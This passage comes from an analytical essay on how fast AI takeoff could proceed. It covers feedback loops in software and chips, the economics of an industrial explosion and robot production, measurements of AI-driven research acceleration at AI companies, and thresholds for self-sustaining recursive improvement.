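| Treating a long-term illness | Months or years | Little, because patients differ |
| Setting a large company's strategy | Years | Little, because rivals and customers change too |

Copies of an AI could pool their experience much more completely than people do. Suppose one treatment helps 55% of patients and another helps 50%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need results from about 3,100 patients to detect that difference. A doctor who sees ten such patients a month would need 26 years to treat that many. If 10,000 copies of an AI each treated ten patients a month, they would reach 3,100 in about a day.

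If the treatment takes six months to work, though, the copies still have to wait six months for the results. They would also have to assign treatments at random, or they might give the better treatment to healthier patients and misread the results. A hospital that did this would be running a clinical trial and would need the required approvals.

Pooling experience helps most with rare events. A problem that one worker meets once in 30 years would come up about once a day among 10,000 copies of an AI. This is a strong answer to Narayanan's point about unusual cases, provided that the developer can update every copy with what one copy learns.

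Pooling helps much less when there are few cases. Suppose a new strategy raises a large company's chance of success from 50% to 55%, and the outcome takes five years to become clear. Even if AI ran every company in the Fortune 500 and tried the strategy in half of them, it would need about 31 years to be confident that the strategy worked. If the strategy raised the chance of success to 70%, fewer than 200 companies would be enough, and the test would take five years. Sales figures and customer complaints would give AI earlier hints, as they do for human managers.

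## How fast could robots, factories and chip plants be built?

An AI that had learned every trade from recordings would still need robots to practise them. A company can copy software in seconds, but someone has to build each robot, the factory that makes it and the power station that runs the factory. How long this takes largely determines how soon superintelligence could transform the world outside the data centre. It also affects AI progress, because more chip plants would mean more computing power for research.

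### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides the ways AI could improve AI into three loops. In the first, AI writes better software. In the second, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor companies, so each chip can do more. In the third, AI and robots build more chip plants, so there are more chips. For each loop, the table gives r (the returns to effort) and the chance that the loop would keep accelerating by itself.

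| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4, before allowing for physical limits | about 65% |
| Chip production | 1, plus any gain from better technology | about 80% |

The slower loops get the higher probabilities because the question is whether each round speeds up the next, not how long a round takes. For chip technology, there are decades of data on this. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. Investment therefore doubled about four times and computing power about twenty times, which is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment.

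Forethought starts from a similar value of r, 5. It lowers this to 3 because human thinking makes up about 60% of the inputs to chip research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also let companies train more capable models. It then cuts the estimate to about 4 because good ideas get harder to find. Many experts think today's kind of chip is close to its physical limits, which would reduce r further.

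Chip production depends least on new discoveries. If twice as many robots in twice as many factories can build twice as many robots, r is already 1. Any improvement in technology raises it above 1, though scarce raw materials could lower it again. The 80% therefore reflects how simple the argument is, and the acceleration might be weak. Even without accelerating, this loop could transform the world. Industry that doubled every year would be about a thousand times as large after ten years.

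Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology feedback loops together, and about 90% for all three loops. These probabilities are rough judgments, and they leave out regulation and any decision to slow down. The loops would also reinforce one another, as in the multi-sector model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

### Why machines have not multiplied already

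A bakery that doubles its ovens but not its bakers won't produce much more bread. A whole economy faces the same limit, because it can turn some of its output into more machines but can't manufacture more workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that this is why the stock of machines has never grown explosively. Robots that could do almost all skilled physical work would remove the limit, because factories could then produce their own workforce.

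The result would be an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories, mines and power stations that produce more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Owners have little reason to build extra factories that nobody can staff, but with robot workers they could profitably reinvest far more.

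All this requires robots much more capable than today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare current robots to "an extremely drunk person" at general tasks. Binder thinks the weakness is mostly in how they are controlled. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robot arms, so machines can already do delicate work with skilled human guidance. On this view, an AI that could do every remote job could also guide a machine. Binder may underrate the difficulty, given how far AI's physical skills have lagged behind its written work, but the argument is still a reason to think better AI would improve many robots without new hardware.

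The explosion could also start before robots can do everything. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe a first phase in which AI directs human workers, then a second in which machines build more machines without human labor.

### How long would an automated economy take to double?

A simple approach is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that works around the clock puts in 8,760 hours a year. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $263,000, so Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would earn back its price in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot that does $250,000 of work a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, so it would pay for itself in a little over five months.

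Neither figure is a doubling time for the economy. A robot's earnings can buy another robot only if a factory has spare capacity to make one, and a new factory needs steel, machine tools and electricity. The price of an hour's work would also fall as robots became common.

A better estimate has to include the whole supply chain. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) uses US government tables of what roughly 400 industries buy from one another. It assumes that robots and computers replace all workers while production methods otherwise stay the same, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything. With plants running as hard as they would in a national emergency, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.79 per year, doubling in about ten and a half months. If robots and their computing cost ten times as much as expected, and plants ran at their normal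 pace, doubling would take just over two years.

Construction delays slow this down, and a simplified calculation shows by how much. Suppose all new equipment becomes useful only after L years. Output from L years ago paid for the equipment that starts work today, and if the economy grows at a rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

g = 0.79 × e^(−gL)

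| Delay before new equipment is useful | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months |
| 3 months | 12.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 5 years | 35 months |

Even a five-year construction delay gives a doubling time of less than three years, because companies start new projects while earlier ones are still being built. Like Ord's minimum generation time, a fixed delay limits the growth rate without stopping growth. Binder expects robot crews to finish large buildings in three to six months. The average delay between installing materials and opening the building would be about half that, since the last materials go in just before it opens.

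Several other assumptions matter about as much as the delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and doubling would take closer to two years if the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs. But Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for production methods better suited to robots and gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time.

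The first doubling would take longer than later ones. Today's economy produces many restaurant meals and few machine tools, so it would first have to build up the industries that make machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation, one of the slowest essential industries to expand, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

The calculation is fairly convincing about what would follow from full automation, but it can't show that full automation will happen. Binder accepts that some tasks might still need people, but argues that if one task in twenty did, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. As in AI research, this growth depends on people moving to the remaining tasks, which is harder when the work is far away, as a copper mine in Chile is for a worker in Ohio.

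### From 70,000 robots to 300 million

Humanoid robots would start from a very low base. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 in 2025. The two years together come to about 70,000 robots, ignoring the few made earlier.

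The manufacturers' own figures fit this estimate. Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids by August (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026), and AgiBot had built 20,000 by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The two companies have about three quarters of the market, which implies a world total of roughly 50,000 by early autumn.

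Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists totals of 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000, the last for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments above 40,000. But if a count is wrong by a factor of two, the number of doublings needed to reach a large robot workforce changes by only one.

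Twelve doublings would turn 70,000 robots into 287 million. If each could work 24 hours a day, together they would work as many hours as more than a billion people. Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months, and at that pace twelve doublings would take six years. They would take 12 years if production doubled every year, or 24 years if it doubled every two years.

The rate is unlikely to stay constant. Denain and Rivière call the six-month trend anomalous, because production is tiny and most buyers want robots for research or publicity rather than useful work. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, demand would be enormous, and factories and parts would limit production.

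Human labour would hardly limit production of the first few million robots, because the factories would need relatively few workers. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these plants would take around 40,000 construction workers, and running them 40,000 to 120,000 people.

Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The basic humanoid in the study uses six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year. Using all of them would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, about eight times the output rate in the third quarter of 2026. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers of all kinds. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière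 think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

They imagine the surge starting at the end of 2027. They think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. If 5 million robots exist by then, six more doublings would bring the total to 320 million. At Binder's original rate of about one doubling a year, that would take until the end of 2036, nine years after robots became good enough. At one doubling every six months, it would take until the end of 2033.

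That would be extraordinarily fast for heavy industry, but slower than the 17-month software example. It assumes, as Denain and Rivière do, that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion until 2030. A superintelligence might organise the expansion better, and robots could help build the early factories.

### Wartime production

Factories have switched to new products very quickly before. After the United States entered the Second World War, its car companies began making aircraft and tanks. Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth in output before and after several such shocks. The last column of the table gives the doubling time implied by the growth rate after each shock.

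| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |

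Car plants could play the same part again. They make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours suggests that if companies converted all the plants, they could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a car weighs roughly ten times as much as a humanoid, so a billion robots would need about as much material as the cars now made each year. At 100 million a year, the workforce of 300 million would take three years to build once the plants were ready and had enough parts.

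Car plants can be converted quickly in peacetime too. Ford changed its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But a country can convert its car plants only once, and each doubling of output after that requires new buildings, more metal and more power. Wartime governments could also order companies to change what they made and ration what civilians bought. A government that feared falling behind a rival might do this again, but a company would have to outbid car buyers for the plants' capacity.

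### Chip plants, power and mines

Robot factories are among the quicker things to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, a new one would take 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant is the usual example of fast construction. Published construction times for it range from 168 days to ten months, presumably because people use different start and end dates.

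Chip plants take longer to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Making the most advanced chips also requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features of a circuit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it ships roughly fifty a year.

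People disagree about whether this would hold up an industrial explosion. In the comments on Binder's first instalment, one reader suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long waits by ordering more at once. The reader doubted that extra spending could expand such a complicated industry quickly enough.

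The reader has a point, since a cheap input isn't necessarily easy to produce in larger quantities. Much depends on how much computing each robot needs. Binder uses an estimate that a human brain's work takes about 1 petaflop per second (a million billion calculations per second). A server with eight current AI chips provides about 30, so 300 million robots would need 10 million servers, or 80 million chips. But the plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the total would be 800 million chips, and lithography might well become the limit. Another commenter suggested making more of the older kinds of chip, which don't need ASML's newest machines.

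MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that new power stations and high-tech factories typically take one to three years to build if permits cause no delay. In practice, permits often do delay them. American power projects that came online in 2023 had typically applied to connect to the grid about five years earlier. New mines take even longer, usually more than 15 years from the discovery of the ore to the start of production, although construction accounts for only a few of those years.

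Expanding existing mines is quicker. Binder also finds that mining matters little for overall growth because it makes up only about 1% of output. Shortages would be more serious after many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar power to raise the world's energy supply 100-fold would take about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits hold about 6.6 billion. The economy would then have to extract copper from poorer rock or use another metal, such as aluminium.

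### The missing half of the debate

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue that people have studied the physical side of takeoff far less carefully than the software side. They find it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. People often also predict that the many brilliant AI workers this creates would produce molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, but Denain and Ho complain that hardly anyone has worked out how hard such things are to build.

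Denain and Ho propose that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, state how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimate how long the job would take. Engineers have done something similar before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples, and that counting the failures might make the method look much worse.

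One argument is that it would be useful to estimate how quickly a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build a technology, even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. If they could build it within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, people would know that a fast forecast depends on AI being much better than the best experts.

The proposal concerns how hard technologies are to develop, which includes research as well as construction. Binder's work on solar power is the only public example Denain and Ho can think of. One part of it, *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, uses energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than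 they can supply the energy to make more panels. This physical limit allows far faster growth than yearly doubling.

Other forecasts of extreme speed are less well supported. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their mass in under a week, which shows that complex physical things can reproduce quickly. Denain and Ho consider this weak evidence about AI because nobody knows whether the comparison holds. Flies can also grow on rotting fruit, while robots need refined metals, magnets and chips from many different factories.

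### Which delays could people remove?

Some of these delays come from the work itself, and others from laws and political choices.

| Project | Technical delays | Legal and political delays |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factories | Installing production lines, making reducers | Planning permission, trade barriers |
| Chip plants | Building clean rooms, adjusting the process, making lithography machines | Permits, export controls |
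| Power | Making turbines, transformers and cables | Grid queues, land rights, local opposition |
| Mines | Exploring, digging, building processing plants | Environmental reviews, lawsuits, land claims |

Regulatory and technical delays overlap. A new power station waits for a grid connection partly because of the grid operator's rules and partly because engineers have to check that the new supply won't overload the lines. But a factory can take under a year to build in China and more than two years in the West, which suggests that a large share of the delay isn't technical.

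Binder doubts that laws would hold back an industrial explosion for long, and so do MacAskill and Moorhouse. They argue that a country that let robots multiply would soon have a much larger industry than one that didn't, so other countries would have to follow or fall behind. Binder also dismisses the time businesses need to adopt new technology, calling a few years "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That may be fair when forecasting a date, but those few years could make up most of the length of a takeoff.

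The argument from competition also assumes that a permissive country could get everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on one Dutch supplier of lithography machines and a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Governments already restrict exports of both the chips and the machines, so a small group of countries could slow an industrial explosion elsewhere if they agreed to. Their control would weaken as other countries learned to make the machines, and AI that was good at engineering would help those countries learn.

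## What do measurements and forecasts say now?

AI systems now do much of the work inside the companies that build them, so any limits that people, chips or slow experiments place on AI research should be starting to show there.

Anthropic has published the most figures. AI wrote a few per cent of the code that the company approved in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Chan and colleagues also cite a broader measure, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with much of the other 74%, and the share it completes grew 26-fold in five months.

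AI does best when the goal is clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark) describes a test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But their solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which fits the worry that small experiments are an imperfect guide to large ones.

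Research judgment is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful turn. It showed models the work up to that point and had a separate Claude judge whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model's proposal was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were rated better only about 20% of the time. Because the moments were sorted by how well the researcher had chosen, an equally good colleague would also do better on most of the first set and worse on most of the second. Together, the two results suggest that the models' judgment is a little below the researchers'.

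### Where the work piles up

Anthropic and OpenAI report the kind of bottlenecks Amdahl's law predicts. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures the agents' running time rather than how much they achieved. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

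OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Its supply of chips had grown a lot too, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and one episode suggests chips are already scarce. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly put other models on the free chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

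### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, trying to measure how fast its models are improving, which lines of code and agent hours don't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

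METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds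 that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now exactly twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

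Outsiders can't check most of this, so they have to rely largely on METR's independent judgment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help competitors.

Anthropic had been more cautious in the public version of its August report, which said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have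 crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A few unusual models could produce an apparent acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores when Mythos Preview appeared, suggests that the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again. METR's finding on training compute is a good reply to this explanation. Anthropic might also optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which is still plausible because the estimate drops so much when other companies' models are included. The writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic of the intelligence explosion, tried to make Mythos Preview's score comparable with published ones.

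METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence about Anthropic's future, but weaker evidence about a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic will probably keep adding chips. A shortage that would stop progress with a fixed stock of chips may not appear while the stock is growing.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

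In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from the eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa reasons that if coding took half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and reviewing, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Since the increase was eightfold, engineers must have found uses for extra code, or AI must have sped up the other work too.

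Others at METR disagree. A reader of Kwa's post described how the conclusion could be wrong. When code is easy to produce, a team can test many more product ideas but still find good ones about as often as before.

Even a real doubling of researchers' output wouldn't double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026) gives two reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Research requires chips for experiments as well as labour, and models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Automated researchers don't directly speed up that growth in compute.

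The table applies these steps in both directions. It assumes that coding and other work matter equally to research labour, that labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, and that software and training compute normally contribute equally to overall progress. With the elasticity of substitution set at 1, eight times as much code gives √8 (about 2.8) times as much research labour, which gives √2.8 (about 1.7) times as much software progress. Training compute grows at its usual pace, so averaging the two gives about 1.3 times as much overall progress.

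| | Starting from 8 times the code | Starting from 2 times the overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 2.8× | 9× |
| Software progress | 1.7× | 3× |
| Overall progress | 1.3× | 2× |

The second column is the top of Cotra's range of 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra then raises the figure to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce isn't growing faster than before, so AI would have to help more and more to keep progress at twice its old pace.

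The two columns don't match, possibly because the code figure is from the spring, while METR's estimate runs to October. AI may also have sped up planning and analysis as well as coding. Or METR's estimate may be too high, since METR wouldn't be surprised by a value of 1.3.

If the second column is right, it is evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. AI could then help mainly by reducing the compute each experiment needs or by wasting fewer experiments. Tripling software progress that way would be hard unless the company had also greatly increased its compute for experiments.

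Researchers' own estimates don't settle the matter. Anthropic staff informally put their current speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but people often overestimate such gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The post calls this very unlikely.

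In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3x, but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of the work. People probably save the most time on low-value tasks.

Controlled trials, by contrast, can underestimate how much AI helps. When METR (2026) paid developers to do some of their tasks without AI, 30% to 50% of them said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they wanted AI's help with them. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and its estimate of the gain was probably too low.

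### Could the acceleration keep itself going?

Twice the pace isn't yet an intelligence explosion. A company could double its pace once and stay there, or depend on a growing supply of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating with the number of people and the amount of compute held fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

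(returns to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first term is equivalent to r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles. If r is 1, research effort has to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by roughly 15% per point, to keep progress from slowing. If it grows faster than that, progress accelerates.

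The middle term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made them four times as productive, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching it.

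Even very large gains for individual researchers, such as the more recently reported 12-fold speed-up, could leave the company well short of the threshold. Spread over the same 16 points, that speed-up is about 16% per point, which would seem to be enough. But the latest models score higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points and the average is lower. And if experiments matter as much as labour, 12 times the labour means only about 3.5 times the research effort, or 8% per point.

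The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table shows the threshold each one implies if the other numbers stay the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Initial training, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5× | Initial training, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | Initial training, the value used in the paper | 15% |
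| 10× | All stages of development | 7% |

The rough figure of 9% is already above the threshold if we use the highest estimate, but far below it if we use the lowest. The low estimates are more relevant if chips stay fixed and many algorithms work well only at large scale. The high estimate includes improvements made after initial training, which often need little compute.

Research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs have jumped and progress has only doubled, the returns to research are lower than the paper assumes, and the threshold is higher. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, because no company has published what it spends on AI labour for research.

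Meeting the condition today also wouldn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Suppose building a model takes two processes that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's resource use to zero would halve the total, and improving it further would be impossible. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speedup a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, where a proper test takes many.

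They also consider an acceleration in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other jobs. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so we can't use it to distinguish this from a general acceleration. In a July note, two of the paper's co-authors at METR (2026) write that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. I think they are right, but the calibration is too rough to show that such an acceleration has begun.

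### Forecasts and the limits they include

The shortest forecasts assume that today's acceleration will compound. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of METR's result implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thinks the result points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Cotra's estimate of how much AI helps now allows for compute and for ideas getting harder to find, but the extrapolation holds only if AI's help keeps outgrowing both, which nobody has yet observed over several years.

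Bodkin's forecast, which builds on that group's work, shifts by 20 months depending on how quickly AI learns to judge what has real value. About half of Tadepalli's simulations allowed an explosion. The simulations include tasks that AI can't do but leave out the compute that experiments need. That is a serious omission, since the AI researchers interviewed in 2026 mentioned compute as a limit more often than data.

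Other forecasts cover only the automation of research, not the acceleration that might follow. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Someone could accept both forecasts and still expect a slow takeoff if they thought each successor would need months of training and many more chips.

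In August 2025, METR published a small study that asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more training compute, would triple. The median expert gave a 20% chance of this by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. One company may have doubled its pace within about a year, which makes these forecasts look low. But they were for a tripling, and a doubling that came partly from one-off gains might go no further.

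Anthropic considers it most likely that AI will do most of the development work while people continue to set the direction. It considers a stall unlikely, but says that limits on energy, chip production or research judgment could cause one. It also expects slow processes outside the laboratory to determine how quickly most people feel the effects, even if AI improves as fast as computing power allows.

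### Which measurements would tell the views apart?

The most informative measurement would be Anthropic's pace of progress a year from now, adjusted for growth in compute. That pace should level off if AI has mostly removed waste, but keep rising if the gains compound. Several other measurements could be used to distinguish these cases sooner.

| Measurement | If the bottlenecks hold | If they give way |
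|---|---|---|
| Progress when AI labour doubles and chips don't | Hardly rises | Rises substantially |
| New algorithms tested at several scales | Most help only large models | Many help small models too |
| Results of small experiments at full scale | Predictions stay unreliable | Predictions keep improving |
| Skills without automatic checks | Fall further behind coding | Keep pace with coding |

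Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would test the first row directly. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but managers who divide up a company's chips probably know whether they are shorter of researchers or compute.

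Industry totals can mislead because their growth can speed up even if no single company is growing faster than before. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

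Benchmarks are also running out of difficult tasks. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to measure the horizon properly. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. AI companies have the best remaining evidence, and OpenAI has said that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

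## In what order would changes come, and would there be time to respond?

If AI keeps advancing fastest where a computer can check the answer, the first large changes will come in software, mathematics and computer security. Laboratory science would follow, beginning with fields where experiments are quick and cheap, and manufacturing and medicine would change last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar order in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers can advance these by reasoning and simulation, and to speed up drug development and particle physics the least.

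Events so far fit this order. By late 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and was writing most of Anthropic's code, while rentosertib had only just entered Phase 3 and most buyers of humanoid robots wanted them for research or publicity.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives several reasons why physical work would change later and more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than those of AI research, and data about them is expensive to collect. Robots also seem to improve more slowly than AI does. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less. Finally, building a robot takes far longer than copying an AI.

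### What could change the order?

Factories could change before robots are ready, because AI could direct human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run organisations, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

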